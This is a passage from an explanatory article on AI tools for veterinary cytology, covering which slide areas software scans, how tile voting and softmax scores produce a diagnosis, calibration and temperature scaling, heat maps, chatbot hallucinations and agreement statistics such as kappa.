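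The software analyzes only the scanned area, so the operator has to compare the suggested area with the smear before scanning. An operator who just clicks through the preview leaves the choice to the software. A vet who opens the AI report later may not notice a poorly chosen area from the highlighted cells. A gallery of clear mast cells supports a finding of mast cells, but a gallery of neutrophils doesn't show whether there are other cells outside the scan. To see which part of the smear was scanned, the vet has to open the scan and hold the slide next to it.

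The term "whole-slide image" can obscure the fact that a scan may cover only part of the slide. IDEXX says that its scanner's images let the pathologist assess "the entire diagnostic yield", unlike those from microscope cameras, which capture only a portion of the slide. But the pathologist gets the entire yield only if the clinic scanned the right slide and the scan area included all the material on it.

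### When software reads the whole slide

Software can classify everything in the scan instead of choosing which part to read. *Application of a convolutional neural network for automatic cytological diagnosis* (Attini, Newing and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with reading areas a person had selected.

The canine cases came from the University of Liverpool's cytology archive. One researcher looked for typical examples of seven tumours: carcinoma, histiocytoma, lymphoma, mast cell tumour, melanoma, plasma cell tumour and soft tissue sarcoma. The researcher excluded poorly differentiated tumours, whose cells have lost many of their identifying features and which would have needed histology or antibody staining. Two board-certified pathologists then reviewed the cases. The team kept cases on which the diagnoses agreed and discarded poor-quality slides, which left 91 cases, 13 of each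 tumour.

The team scanned one slide per case, and an operator marked its most representative, cellular area. A program cut that area into tiles, small squares that the software classifies one at a time. A researcher then hand-picked tiles that showed obvious diagnostic features and had diagnostic material covering at least a fifth of the image. Nearly every case yielded 204 of these tiles. The researcher also collected tiles showing only blood cells, protein or empty glass, to teach the software to recognize background.

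Attini and colleagues trained three versions of the software and held back a different group of cases from each. They used all the tiles from a case for either training or testing, because tiles from one slide share its staining and cells, and training on some of them would give the software an unfair advantage with the rest. The three versions labelled 79.3%, 89.5% and 90.1% of their test tiles correctly. The team further tested the version that scored 89.5% on its 28 held-back cases, four of each tumour type.

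| Material from the same 28 cases | Tiles used per case | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Tiles selected by a person | 204 | 28 of 28 (100%) |
| Whole slide | 9,358 (median, without background) | 26 of 28 (92.9%) |

In both tests, the most common tumour label among the tiles became the diagnosis. On whole slides, the software misdiagnosed one melanoma and one plasma cell tumour.

If each pixel is a quarter of a micrometre wide, as is usual at this magnification, 204 tiles cover about as much of the slide as 11 microscope fields. The median whole-slide reading covered about 500 fields, some 46 times as much. Whole-slide reading produced two more errors than reading the tiles.

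The software and the slides were the same, so those two errors prove that the area can change the answer. They are too few to show that selected areas work better in general. If the two methods were equally good, two disagreements would both favour the same method half the time. Chance would become an unlikely explanation only with six disagreements that all favoured the same method, which would happen about 3% of the time if the methods were equally good. At the rate in this study, six disagreements would take about 84 cases.

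With 28 cases, the accuracy of each method is also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval is 88% to 100% for the selected tiles and 77% to 99% for whole slides. The true difference could be zero or much larger than seven points.

The comparison also favoured the selected tiles. The person who picked them was preparing labelled examples of tumours that pathologists had already diagnosed, so presumably knew which features to look for. A vet examining a new lump has no diagnosis to guide the choice. The perfect score therefore reflects both the software and an informed person's selection, and Brooker and colleagues' photographs suggest that a less experienced person would choose less well.

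The software had also been trained on this same kind of tile. A whole slide contains many other tiles, with half a cell at the edge, smudged nuclei, or tumour cells covering less than a fifth of the image. Training the software on more of these might improve whole-slide readings without anyone having to choose an area.

Both scores are probably too high for ordinary practice. Attini and colleagues chose the training settings partly by accuracy on the test cases, which gives the software a small advantage on those cases. More importantly, every slide was a typical example of one of the seven tumours the software could name, so the test included no lipomas, cysts or inflamed lumps without a tumour. They write that their accuracy likely overestimates routine performance, and they call for a test on consecutive cases from several laboratories, with non-diagnostic samples included.

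A small group of tumour cells can also be outvoted when the software reads the whole slide. Suppose a slide has 10,000 tiles, of which 200 show mast cell tumour and 9,800 show only blood and inflammation. If the software recognises all 200 but mistakes 3% of the others for sarcoma, sarcoma will get 294 votes and mast cell tumour only 200. These numbers are invented, but Attini and colleagues list sensitivity to the amount of background as a weakness of whole-slide reading. Its strength is coverage, since a person who selects one area can miss a small focus elsewhere.

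A map would help a reader detect both problems. The Liverpool software coloured every tile by its label and laid the colours over the slide, so a person could see whether a diagnosis came from one solid patch or from scattered tiles among the blood. A reader can't see that difference in a report that gives only a diagnosis and a few cell pictures.

### Material beyond the edge of the scan

A system that reads the whole scan can still miss part of the sample. *Evaluation of the VETSCAN IMAGYST* (Nagamori, Sedlak and colleagues, 2020) reports an example from a test of an earlier use of the Imagyst platform, detecting parasite eggs in faeces. Several of the researchers worked for Zoetis.

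In one study, researchers prepared and scanned slides from 100 dog and cat samples, and parasitologists read the same slides under the microscope. The software's egg counts correlated well with the parasitologists' counts (0.83 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect). But the scanner covered a fixed area that excluded the border of the coverslip and everything beyond it. The parasitologists occasionally saw eggs there, especially when the operator had put too much solution on the slide, and the software could not detect those eggs.

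The parasitologists could identify these misses only because they had the slide. In a clinic, a report of no eggs would have looked the same whether the slide was clean or the eggs had floated to the edge.

Zoetis now tells operators to place two to four loops of faecal material around the edge of a target circle and to put the coverslip over the target area. *Validation of Vetscan Imagyst®*, a later study that tested the system on horse faeces, used a different scanner model and describes a scan of the entire prepared slide. The 2020 finding may therefore no longer apply to faecal tests, and it did not include measurements on lumps. It still gives clinics a reason to check where the scan ends, particularly when a smear runs past the coverslip.

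Sparse targets remain hard to find even within the scanned area. *Further evaluation and validation of the VETSCAN IMAGYST* (Nagamori, Sedlak and colleagues, 2021) compared the software with experts who read the same slides for *Giardia*, a very small parasite. The software detected 25 of the 33 positive samples (75.8%). It found only 5 of the 12 samples that contained ten or fewer cysts per gram of faeces, compared with 20 of the other 21 (95.2%).

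The sampling formula predicts this kind of loss when a reader examines only some of the fields. Here the software analyzed the whole scanned area, so it must have missed cysts that were in its images, unless they lay outside the scan. Missing a single cyst can change the result from positive to negative when a slide has only one or two, but a slide with hundreds can still be reported as positive after many misses.

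### Cells that are out of focus

A slide also has depth, and a scanner usually records only one level of it. The thickness that a microscope objective can keep in focus is roughly

*d* = *λ*/NA²

where *λ* is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, describes how wide a cone of light the lens collects. The scanner in the 2020 faecal study had an NA of 0.75. With green light of 0.55 micrometres, that gives a depth of about 1 micrometre. Cells in a thin smear dry almost flat, so most of their detail fits within or close to that depth. A clump several cells deep doesn't fit, and most of it is blurred wherever the scanner sets the focus.

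A scanner can imitate a microscope's fine focus by photographing the same area at several depths (a z-stack), but ten depths mean roughly ten times as many images to capture and store. Bertram and colleagues think a single depth at 400× magnification may be enough for body fluids that a centrifuge has spread in a thin layer, while bone marrow may need several depths and a higher resolution. They base this on their own experience and describe the evidence for digital cytology as limited.

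Like a good cytologist, the Liverpool software relied on single cells and clusters one cell thick, and made little use of thick, three-dimensional clusters with poor detail. Attini and colleagues found this by making heat maps that show which parts of a tile most influenced its label, and looking at 100 randomly chosen tiles from each category.

This becomes a problem when the diagnostic cells are mainly in the clumps. Carcinoma cells are the most likely to be there because they stick together. The software correctly labelled a median of 91% of the selected tiles from carcinomas. On whole slides the median was 49%, the lowest of the seven tumours, although the software still diagnosed all four carcinomas correctly. Thick clusters may explain part of the drop, but the study didn't test that.

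For people reading from a screen, the loss of focus doesn't seem to matter much, at least for common diagnoses. Bertram and colleagues summarise a study by Bonsembiante and others of 60 cytology samples from dogs and cats. The correct diagnoses came from histology or from flow cytometry, a laboratory method for identifying lymphoid cells. Three readers were right in 65–73% of cases with whole-slide images and 65–78% with the microscope, and the difference wasn't significant.

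Descriptions of cell details are less consistent between scans and glass slides. In a second study by Bonsembiante's group, the same reader described the cells of 44 canine lymphomas from both z-stacked scans and glass slides. Agreement on individual features was only fair to moderate, with kappas of 0.34 to 0.52. Some of that disagreement might also have appeared if the reader had examined the glass slides twice.

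The clearest weakness of digital scans is in showing very small objects. Bertram and colleagues list small foci of disease, microorganisms and fine details of the nucleus among the main sources of disagreement between digital images and the microscope in human tissue pathology. Veterinary Practice News' *Digital cytology* raises a similar concern about missed bacteria in veterinary samples, but notes that no published study had tested it. A scan without visible bacteria is weak evidence against infection. If infection is a serious possibility, someone should look at the slide itself, using the fine focus.

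## How the software reaches a diagnosis and how far to believe its confidence

Attini and colleagues published the code and training images for the Liverpool software, so readers can trace a diagnosis from the pixels to the finding. Commercial analysers may differ in the details, but any program that labels small pieces of a slide must combine those labels into one finding.

### From tiles to one finding

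The Liverpool program cuts the scan into tiles 512 pixels wide, then shrinks each one to 299 pixels, the size its network accepts. Shrinking loses fine detail, which may reduce accuracy. *Advancing Veterinary Cytology with Deep Learning* (Pacholec, 2025) found that higher magnification works better for training networks on cytology.

The network is a convolutional neural network, which passes each tile through many layers of small filters. Early filters respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later ones combine these into larger patterns such as granules or nuclei. The last layer produces eight raw scores, one for each of the seven tumours and one for background. A function called softmax converts the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

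*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / [exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + … + exp(*z*₈)]

Here *z*ₖ is the raw score for class *k*, and *p*ₖ is the final class score. The software labels each tile with its highest-scoring class, and the most common label other than background becomes the diagnosis. Each tile counts equally, so a tile that scores 0.99 for melanoma counts no more than one that scores 0.35.

Other programs find individual cells, label each one and count them. Neal and colleagues give the example of a classifier that sorts the cells in a blood smear into segmented neutrophils, band neutrophils and everything else. Counting cells gives crowded areas more weight than tile voting does, because in tile voting a tile with forty lymphocytes and a tile with one mast cell each get one vote.

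### Why a share of tiles is not a probability

On one of the 28 whole slides in the Liverpool test, the software labelled 62.9% of the non-background tiles as mast cell tumour, but the dog had a melanoma. The percentage is the share of tiles given that label, not the chance that the dog had that tumour. On the four carcinoma slides, 45–51% was enough for a correct diagnosis.

The percentage measures how much of the material on the slide received a particular label. A thinner smear, or one with more inflammatory cells, can change it even when the tumour is the same. Unlike the positive predictive value, it does not account for how common each tumour is.

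Thousands of tiles are weaker evidence than thousands of independent opinions, because tiles from one slide share the same dog, smear and stain. Whatever causes the software to mislabel one tile is likely to make it mislabel many more. If its mistakes on different tiles were unrelated and it labelled each tile correctly 60% of the time, a vote of 9,000 tiles would practically never be wrong, but two of the 28 votes were.

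The candidate diagnoses can be as useful as their percentages, because the software confuses some tumours more often than others. In most of the tile errors, it confused plasma cell tumours, histiocytomas and sarcomas with each other, or sarcomas with carcinomas. It rarely confused lymphoma with mast cell tumour.

### Tumours that are not on the list

Because softmax scores always add up to 1, they measure how well a label fits compared with the other labels on the list. Suppose one class has a raw score of 1 and the other seven each have −2. Softmax gives the first class 74%. If the raw scores were 11 and 8 instead, it would still get 74%, because softmax depends only on the differences between raw scores. A tile that barely resembles any of the tumours can therefore get the same final score as one that strongly resembles several.

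The Liverpool list has no lipoma, papilloma or adenoma. The software would probably label a slide from a sebaceous adenoma, a benign tumour of the skin's oil glands, as one of the seven listed tumours. Carcinoma is a likely label because it is the only epithelial tumour on the list, and the dog's owner would then hear that a harmless lump was cancer.

The background label doesn't solve this, because the software doesn't count background tiles when it chooses a diagnosis. If it labelled 99% of a slide as background, it would still produce a diagnosis from the other 1%.

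Developers can add an "other" class, but it works only for lesions similar to the examples they collect for it. They can also let the software abstain (return no diagnosis) when the top score or the margin is too low. Abstention works best when the scores are split between two listed tumours. It can fail when an unlisted tumour looks like one listed tumour and gets a high score.

Zoetis recommends expert review for results outside the AI Masses profiles, so its software can evidently return such results. To judge how far to trust a named diagnosis, a vet would need to know how often the software gives one to a type of lump that isn't on its list.

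### Using the margin to choose which slides to check

The margin is the percentage of tiles assigned to the first diagnosis minus the percentage assigned to the second. Seven of the 28 whole slides had margins below 31 percentage points.

| Case | True diagnosis | Software's diagnosis | Second choice | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93 | Plasma cell tumour | **Sarcoma**, 34.5% (wrong) | Melanoma, 24.8% | 9.7 |
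| 43 | Carcinoma | Carcinoma, 45.2% | Lymphoma, 34.9% | 10.3 |
| 8 | Mast cell tumour | Mast cell tumour, 43.6% | Melanoma, 25.6% | 18.0 |
| 33 | Carcinoma | Carcinoma, 48.8% | Sarcoma, 26.3% | 22.5 |
| 37 | Carcinoma | Carcinoma, 50.9% | Sarcoma, 23.5% | 27.4 |
| 14 | Mast cell tumour | Mast cell tumour, 61.9% | Melanoma, 31.4% | 30.5 |
| 73 | Melanoma | **Mast cell tumour**, 62.9% (wrong) | Melanoma, 32.3% | 30.6 |

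The other 21 slides had margins of 32.7 to 95.4 points, and the software diagnosed all of them correctly.

If a clinic checks every slide with a margin under 15 points, one of the cut-offs for which Attini and colleagues give counts, it checks cases 93 and 43. It catches one of the two errors but misses the other, a melanoma that the software diagnosed as a mast cell tumour. With a threshold just above 30.6 points, the clinic catches both errors but has to check seven slides, five of which the software diagnosed correctly.

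The higher threshold was chosen to catch the errors in this test, so catching them all doesn't show that it would work on new cases. Anyone who knows which diagnoses are wrong can set the threshold just above the widest margin among them and catch every error in that set, even if the margins are random numbers. Without case 73 in the test, the same method would have put the threshold just above 9.7 points, and the wrong diagnosis of a later melanoma like case 73 would have been accepted.

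A fair test sets the threshold on one set of slides and applies it to another. Even then, 21 correct diagnoses out of 21 would be compatible with a true error rate as high as 13%.

Case 73 is also a reason to be careful with margins in general. When the software read only hand-picked tiles from that slide, it correctly diagnosed melanoma with a margin of 1.4 points. When it read the whole slide, it wrongly diagnosed mast cell tumour with a margin of 30.6 points.

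Dark granules may be the cause, since melanoma cells often contain dark pigment and mast cells contain purple granules. The software also labelled 26–31% of the tiles as melanoma on two of the four mast cell tumour slides. Attini and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

Showing the second choice would have helped with the melanoma but not with case 93, where the true diagnosis came third with 23.4% of the tiles. The correct diagnosis was in the top three in all 28 cases, although three diagnoses picked at random from the seven would include it 43% of the time.

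### What calibration measures

Model calibration is how closely the software's confidence matches how often it is right. If the software is well calibrated, about nine in ten of its reports with 90% confidence are correct. Developers can turn a score or margin into something closer to a probability by collecting many slides with known diagnoses, grouping them by score, and counting how often the software was right in each group.

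A reliability table displays this match. The figures here are made up and describe 200 reports.

| Stated confidence | Reports | Average confidence | Correct reports | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–69% | 20 | 60% | 13 | 65% | 5 points |
| 70–89% | 40 | 80% | 30 | 75% | 5 points |
| 90–100% | 140 | 97% | 126 | 90% | 7 points |

A vet who accepts every report in the bottom row would expect about four errors and would get 14.

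The expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the table in one number. It averages the gaps, giving more weight to groups with more reports:

ECE = Σ (*n*_b / *N*) × |*a*_b − *c*_b|

For each group *b*, *n*_b is the number of reports, *a*_b is the share that were correct and *c*_b is the average confidence. *N* is the total number of reports. In the example, the ECE is 0.1 × 5 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.7 × 7 = 6.4 points, or 0.064.

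A low ECE doesn't mean the confidence figures are useful. Software that gave every report a confidence of 80% and was right 80% of the time would have an ECE of zero, but a vet couldn't use its confidence to tell which reports were wrong.

### Correcting the confidence

The usual correction is temperature scaling, in which developers divide all the raw scores by one number, the temperature *T*, before softmax. They choose the *T* that makes the confidence fit best on labelled images held back from training. A *T* above 1 lowers the confidence and a *T* below 1 raises it, but the top label stays the same. In the earlier example with raw scores of 1 and −2, the top label's confidence is 74% with no scaling, 39% with *T* = 2 and 93% with *T* = 0.655.

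Temperature scaling can work very well on images from the same source. In *Reliability-Aware Ensemble Classification Under Class Imbalance*, Albzour and Lam (2026) trained networks on 962 images of cervical cells in four categories, from normal to cancer. Temperature scaling cut the best single network's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.073 to 0.004.

The figure is low mostly because most of the images were easy to classify. The network correctly labelled all 725 normal and low-grade images, usually with near-certain confidence. Its three errors were all confusions between high-grade lesions and cancer, which together made up only 237 images. Groups with few images ranged from 0% to 100% correct but had little effect on the average. To decide whether to believe a "90% mast cell tumour" result, a clinic needs the calibration for that diagnosis, not for all reports together.

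Researchers can also make calibration look better by choosing a method after seeing the results. *Reliability-Aware Hybrid-K Ensemble Selection for Cervical Cytology Classification* (2026) compared scaled and unscaled confidence on each test group, kept whichever had the lower ECE, and then measured calibration on the same group. The paper discloses this, but the resulting figures are probably too favourable for new images, as they would be for a margin threshold placed around known errors.

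Temperature scaling would not change the shares, the margin or the diagnosis in a vote like Liverpool's, because it leaves each tile's top label the same. Developers would have to calibrate the result for the whole slide, which takes far more than 28 slides with known diagnoses.

### Letting the software abstain

For abstention, the order of the confidence scores matters more than their exact values. If the wrong reports have the lowest scores, a clinic can check those and accept the rest, even if reports scored at 90% are actually correct 97% of the time.

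Albzour and Lam (2026), in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, tested this on 917 images of single cervical cells, which two networks classified as normal or abnormal. They ranked the predictions from most to least confident and looked for the first error. They compared the better network alone with the average of both.

| | Better network alone | Average of both networks |
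|---|---|---|
| Errors in 917 images | 31 | 25 |
| Abnormal images missed | 10 | 14 |
| Calibration error (ECE) | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| Images accepted before the first error | 18.3% | 72.8% |

The averaged version had slightly worse calibration, but its confidence scores were much better at separating errors from correct results. Averaging pulls scores towards the middle, which makes the percentages less accurate, but it also reduces the effect of a confident mistake by one network when the other disagrees.

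The figures for the first error exaggerate the practical difference, because a single confident mistake can change them greatly and the researchers found these cut-offs only after they knew the errors. The average error rate over all possible cut-offs is a steadier measure. It was 0.45% for the better network and 0.22% for the two networks averaged together, and the averaged networks did better in all five test groups. However, they missed four more abnormal images, and this measure gives missed abnormalities and false alarms equal weight.

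If a clinic sets the confidence threshold high enough to remove nearly all errors, the software may decline to diagnose so many samples that it saves little work. A developer who claims high accuracy "when confident" should therefore also report the share of samples on which the software was confident.

### Confidence on images from another laboratory

Neither of these cervical studies tested images from a second laboratory. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026), a study of leukaemia cell images, warns that a model that is well calibrated on its development data may not stay well calibrated on an independent group of patients.

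In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) show how this can happen with chest X-rays. They trained two networks to detect pneumothorax (air around the lung) and pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). They fitted the temperatures on 202 images from the original source, then tested the networks on more than 1,700 images from another hospital system. The networks' AUC, which measures ranking, fell by 8 to 13 points.

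Temperature scaling barely changed the expected calibration error on the new images. But it raised the average confidence of wrong answers in all four combinations of network and disease, for instance from 70% to 74% in one and from 83% to 86% in another.

Scaling was bound to raise confidence. The networks' confidence had been too low on the original images, so all the fitted temperatures were below 1, and a temperature below 1 raises the confidence of every answer, right or wrong. On the new images, confidence rose but calibration didn't improve. Some of the "wrong" answers may have been right, since the reference labels came from an automatic system, but this wouldn't explain why scaling failed to help.

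The effect may not be the same size in cytology as in X-rays, but the same mechanism applies, because developers choose the temperature using one set of images and then apply it to all others. A clinic with a different stain or mix of cases can't assume that a stated 90% means the same thing on its own slides.

### Whether heat maps reveal errors

Attini and colleagues made their heat maps with Grad-CAM, a common method that marks the most influential areas in warm colours. The network's last convolutional layer contains coarse maps, each showing where one learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights each map by how much the label's score would rise if that pattern were stronger, adds the maps together, and keeps the positive values.

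A heat map can therefore show that the software used cells instead of dust or empty glass, but not that it named those cells correctly. Attini and colleagues drew each map for the label the software had chosen, so if it mistook a melanoma cell for a mast cell, the map could still highlight the very cell a pathologist would look at.

The colours can also mislead. Each Liverpool map had its own colour scale, so the strongest area could appear red whether the evidence for the label was strong or weak. The researchers judged the maps by eye, found that they mostly highlighted tumour cells, and called this "very encouraging". A vet would need to know whether the maps for wrong labels looked different from those for right ones, but the researchers did not report this.

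Zhang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers. One of their networks made 18 confident, correct findings of pneumothorax, and in 15 of them the map highlighted the upper right part of the lung. The map highlighted the same area in all eight of the network's confident false alarms. The researchers think the network had learned where pneumothorax usually appeared in its training images instead of what it looks like.

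In this study, the maps helped researchers find a fault across many images, but those researchers already knew the correct answers. A doctor looking at only one of the eight false alarms would have seen nothing unusual in its map. The maps were more useful for confident misses, where they highlighted the edges of the image and areas outside the lungs.

Likewise, if the map in a cytology report highlights stain deposits or the edge of a coverslip, the vet should check the slide. Even if it highlights cells, the vet still has to decide what they are.

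### Written reports and general chatbots

Some AI systems write a description of the cells instead of choosing from a list. These vision-language models take an image and a request, then generate text one piece at a time, favouring words likely to follow from the image and the text so far. General chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini now work this way. They aren't limited to a fixed list and can name any tumour that appeared in their training data, but they can also describe things that aren't in the image.

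Neal and colleagues define a hallucination as output that has no basis in reality or conflicts with the input. In cytology, a model could report eosinophils in a photograph that contains none. Text about mast cell tumours often mentions eosinophils, so a model that has already generated that diagnosis is likely to mention them too. In *Exploring General-Purpose Autonomous Multimodal Agents for Pathology Report Generation*, Aubreville et al. (2026) write that general models have probably been trained on many descriptions linking cell features to diagnoses but few examples of the diagnostic work itself. They add that hallucinations are more likely with rare material.

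Cytology is hard for general models because the diagnosis can depend on small details of the nucleus. *Singpath-VL Technical Report* (2026) argues that ordinary collections of medical images and text don't teach these details well enough.

Asking the software for a full report can make it more likely to invent findings. In *Prompt engineering and diagnostic accuracy of multimodal large language models*, researchers gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet eight photographs of a thyroid aspirate and asked them to fill in seven fixed headings, including nuclear features, background and notable findings. The last heading allowed a non-diagnostic category, but the other six still called for a description, however little the photographs showed.

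*DiagR1* (2025), a paper on reports for digestive tissue, describes GPT-4o inventing some microscopic findings. It also praises its own model for writing detailed descriptions of a case whose original report had none. Without an expert description for comparison, the detail alone doesn't show that the model's description was right.

#### Answers without an image

A model can also describe an image it never received. *MIRAGE* (2026) calls this "mirage reasoning" and reports that leading models did it in detail, including signs of disease. One model without access to any images got the top score on a standard set of questions about chest X-rays. It must have worked out many of the answers from the wording of the questions, so a high score on such a test doesn't prove that a model can read X-rays.

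Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, tested 14 vision-language models on 19,004 samples from ten subject areas. They report that the models answered without relevant visual evidence at rates of 57.3% to 75.0%. A separate program that checked whether the image matched the question reduced these rates to 5.9–7.2% in its best versions.

Developers can also train a model to decline to answer. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), the trained model stopped answering when the image was blank, but it still sometimes answered when given a real image of the right kind that belonged to a different question. It also declined some valid images. In a clinic, if someone uploaded a photograph from the wrong patient, such a model could produce a report that looks like any other.

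#### Chatbots on cytology photographs

In *Large Language Models Utility for Rapid On-Site Evaluation in Interventional Pulmonology*, Flaschner, Kramer and colleagues (2026) gave chatbots photographs of cells from 48 human biopsy procedures, mostly on the lungs. A lung specialist had chosen one to three fields from each smear. Tissue examination found cancer in 38 cases and benign disease or normal lung in the other ten.

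ChatGPT-5 "thinking" labelled all 38 cancers malignant, suspicious or atypical, but it did the same for seven of the ten benign samples. It was right in 41 of 48 cases (85%), while a program that flagged every sample would have been right in 38 (79%). Counting "atypical" as benign reduced its sensitivity from 100% to 43%, so much of its apparent success came from giving cancers this uncertain label.

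ChatGPT-4o detected 32 of the 38 cancers but wrongly flagged seven of the ten benign samples. The hospital's cytologists had a sensitivity of 71% and a specificity of 78% on the cases they read. The study's results for standard ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 are unreliable as printed, because the percentages don't match the case counts and the two models' figures seem to have been swapped.

In the closest veterinary test, Di Napoli, Zumbo and colleagues (2026, *Generative AI in Veterinary Pathology*) used a GPT-5-based model on 51 canine skin tumours. The final diagnosis was fully correct in 34 cases (66.7%), partly correct in 12 and wrong in five (9.8%). It was fully correct for 11 of the 18 round cell tumours. The mistakes included confusion between histiocytoma and mast cell tumour.

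These results are little evidence of how well the model reads cytology alone. It used photographs of the lump, images of loose cells and images of tissue, and a pathologist had chosen the microscope fields. It would probably have done worse with only an aspirate.

The "partly correct" group also needs care because it included cases in which the model called a melanocytoma, a benign tumour, a melanoma. The model had identified the right family of tumours, but an owner would hear that a benign lump was cancer. Di Napoli and colleagues found that the text could be well organised and credible even when the diagnosis was wrong, so a well-written report does not justify skipping the slide check.

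The study also asked the model for three possible diagnoses with percentages adding up to 100, which leaves no room for a fourth. It scored the diagnoses but not the percentages. The model generates such percentages as part of its text, and unless someone has compared them with known diagnoses, they have no established connection to how often the model is right.

*Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (2026) made that comparison, using small images of human bowel tissue. On 8,003 images, the medical model MedGemma never stated a confidence below 90%, although the paper's totals imply that at least 38% of its answers were wrong. A threshold below 90% would therefore have caught none of the errors. Temperature scaling gave a fitted temperature of 200, which pushes the confidence in nearly every answer towards 50%.

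## What agreement with an external laboratory shows

A clinic can't tell from confidence scores how often its AI reports are right, so it relies on tests in which the software and pathologists read the same samples. Makers usually summarise the results as a percentage. That percentage depends on how the researchers count matches, which samples they choose and how often the pathologists are wrong.

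### Counting agreement

Suppose the software and an external laboratory both examine 100 slides for mast cell tumour.

| | Laboratory: tumour | Laboratory: no tumour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software: tumour | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Software: no tumour | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Percent agreement, the share of slides on which both give the same answer, is 90% here. Most of those matches are slides without a tumour, which are easy to agree on because they are common.

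Positive agreement covers only the tumour findings. Each reader reported ten tumours, for 20 findings in total. Both readers reported a tumour on the same five slides, which account for ten of those findings, so positive agreement is 10/20, or 50%. Negative agreement, calculated the same way, is 170/180, or 94%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for matches that would occur by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

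Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, 0.90. The expected agreement, *p*ₑ, is what two readers would reach if each randomly labelled 10% of the slides as tumours. They would both say "tumour" on 0.1 × 0.1 of the slides and both say "no tumour" on 0.9 × 0.9, for a total of 0.82. Kappa is then 0.08/0.18, or 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The same 90% can describe very different software:

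| Results on 100 slides | Percent agreement | Positive agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive 5, both negative 85, ten disagreements split evenly | 90% | 50% | 0.44 |
| Both positive 45, both negative 45, ten disagreements split evenly | 90% | 90% | 0.80 |
| Software calls every slide negative, laboratory finds ten tumours | 90% | 0% | 0 |

None of these measures shows whether the disagreements are mostly false alarms or missed tumours. If nine of the ten are false alarms and one is a missed tumour, the software finds five of the laboratory's six tumours (83%). If nine are missed tumours and one is a false alarm, it finds five of 14 (36%). In both cases, percent agreement is 90%, positive agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.45. A vet needs the four counts to tell the two cases apart.

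The counts also show how little evidence there may be. A test on 100 slides may include only ten with a tumour. If five of those ten are found, the detection rate is 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 81%.

With a longer list of diagnoses, percent agreement and ordinary kappa count all disagreements equally. Confusing a histiocytoma with a keratin cyst lowers the software's score as much as confusing a mast cell tumour with a lipoma, though missing a mast cell tumour can do the dog far more harm.

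### How much people disagree with each other

Agreement of 85% with a pathologist could be poor or excellent, depending on how well two pathologists agree on the same slides. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Microscopic Examination of Adhesive Tape Strip Cytology Slides*, Mpairamoglou, Tapes and colleagues (2026) measured how much twelve examiners varied in the seemingly simple task of looking for *Malassezia*, a yeast that normally lives on dogs' skin but can multiply and inflame it.

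One examiner was a board-certified dermatologist, four had extensive experience of skin cytology, and seven were interns or students. After an hour's training, they read 20 slides of material lifted from the skin with adhesive tape, then read them again at least two weeks later. Each slide came with a photograph of a different dog, and the photograph determined the rule for a positive result. For the 12 slides with a photograph of an itchy dog, one yeast anywhere was enough. For the other eight, the examiners had to find an average of at least one yeast per field.

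The examiners recorded their answers after 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 fields. On the 12 "itchy" slides, they repeated their own answer 77% of the time on average after ten fields and 81% after 50, and the number of fields made no significant difference. Agreement between examiners was fair on these slides (overall kappa 0.38) and moderate on the other eight (0.51). Mpairamoglou and colleagues judged both levels too low for clinical use.

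Examining more fields raised the share of positive readings on the 12 slides from 49.7% after ten fields to 68.8% after 50. When a single yeast makes a slide positive, each extra field is another chance to find one, so a slide that is negative after ten fields may be positive after 50.

The researchers think the most likely cause of the disagreement is that yeasts lie unevenly on the tape and the examiners looked at different fields each time. They had no reference standard, so they couldn't separate this from mistakes in recognising yeasts. Pathologists who read the same digital scan would probably agree more often.

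The study also shows how kappa can mislead. After 50 fields, one examiner gave the same answer in both rounds on ten of the 12 slides (83%), yet had a kappa of 0. This examiner must have given all 12 slides the same answer in one of the rounds. The agreement expected by chance is then also 83%, and kappa measures only agreement beyond chance. Kappa can fall sharply whenever one answer is much more common than the other, which is why Mpairamoglou and colleagues also reported percent agreement.

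Qualifications did not guarantee consistency either. On a second reading of the 12 slides, the dermatologist gave the same answer for 75–92% of them, depending on the number of fields, while one of the less experienced examiners did so for 92–100%. With so few slides, that difference may be due to chance. An examiner can also be consistently wrong, for instance by mistaking the same speck of stain for a yeast both times.

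For tumours, Bertram and colleagues describe a better way to judge a new method. Using tissue from 80 canine skin tumours, they compared the agreement between microscope and screen with the agreement between two microscope readings. For all tumours together, the screen was "non-inferior", meaning any loss stayed within a set limit. For round cell tumours and grading mast cell tumours, results on screen were slightly lower and didn't meet that standard.

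A maker who says that software is "comparable" to pathologists should also report how often pathologists agree with each other. The claim is reasonable if the software agrees with each of two pathologists on 84% of the slides and they agree with each other on 85%, but not if they agree with each other on 97%. The maker should also report results separately for each kind of tumour. In the tissue study, the overall figure hid a weakness in round cell tumours, which make up most of the AI Masses tumour list.

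### When the laboratory is wrong

Suppose 100 lumps include 20 mast cell tumours. The laboratory finds 18 of them and wrongly reports mast cell tumours in four of the other 80 lumps, so it reports 22 in all. Perfect software would flag only the 20 real tumours, which include 18 of the laboratory's 22. A study that used the laboratory as its reference standard would therefore put the software's sensitivity at 82%, and would give 100% to software that copied all the laboratory's mistakes.

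Software trained on pathologists' labels tends to copy those labels. They may reflect a laboratory's habits, such as calling doubtful round cells in young dogs histiocytomas, and the software is then scored as correct for repeating them.

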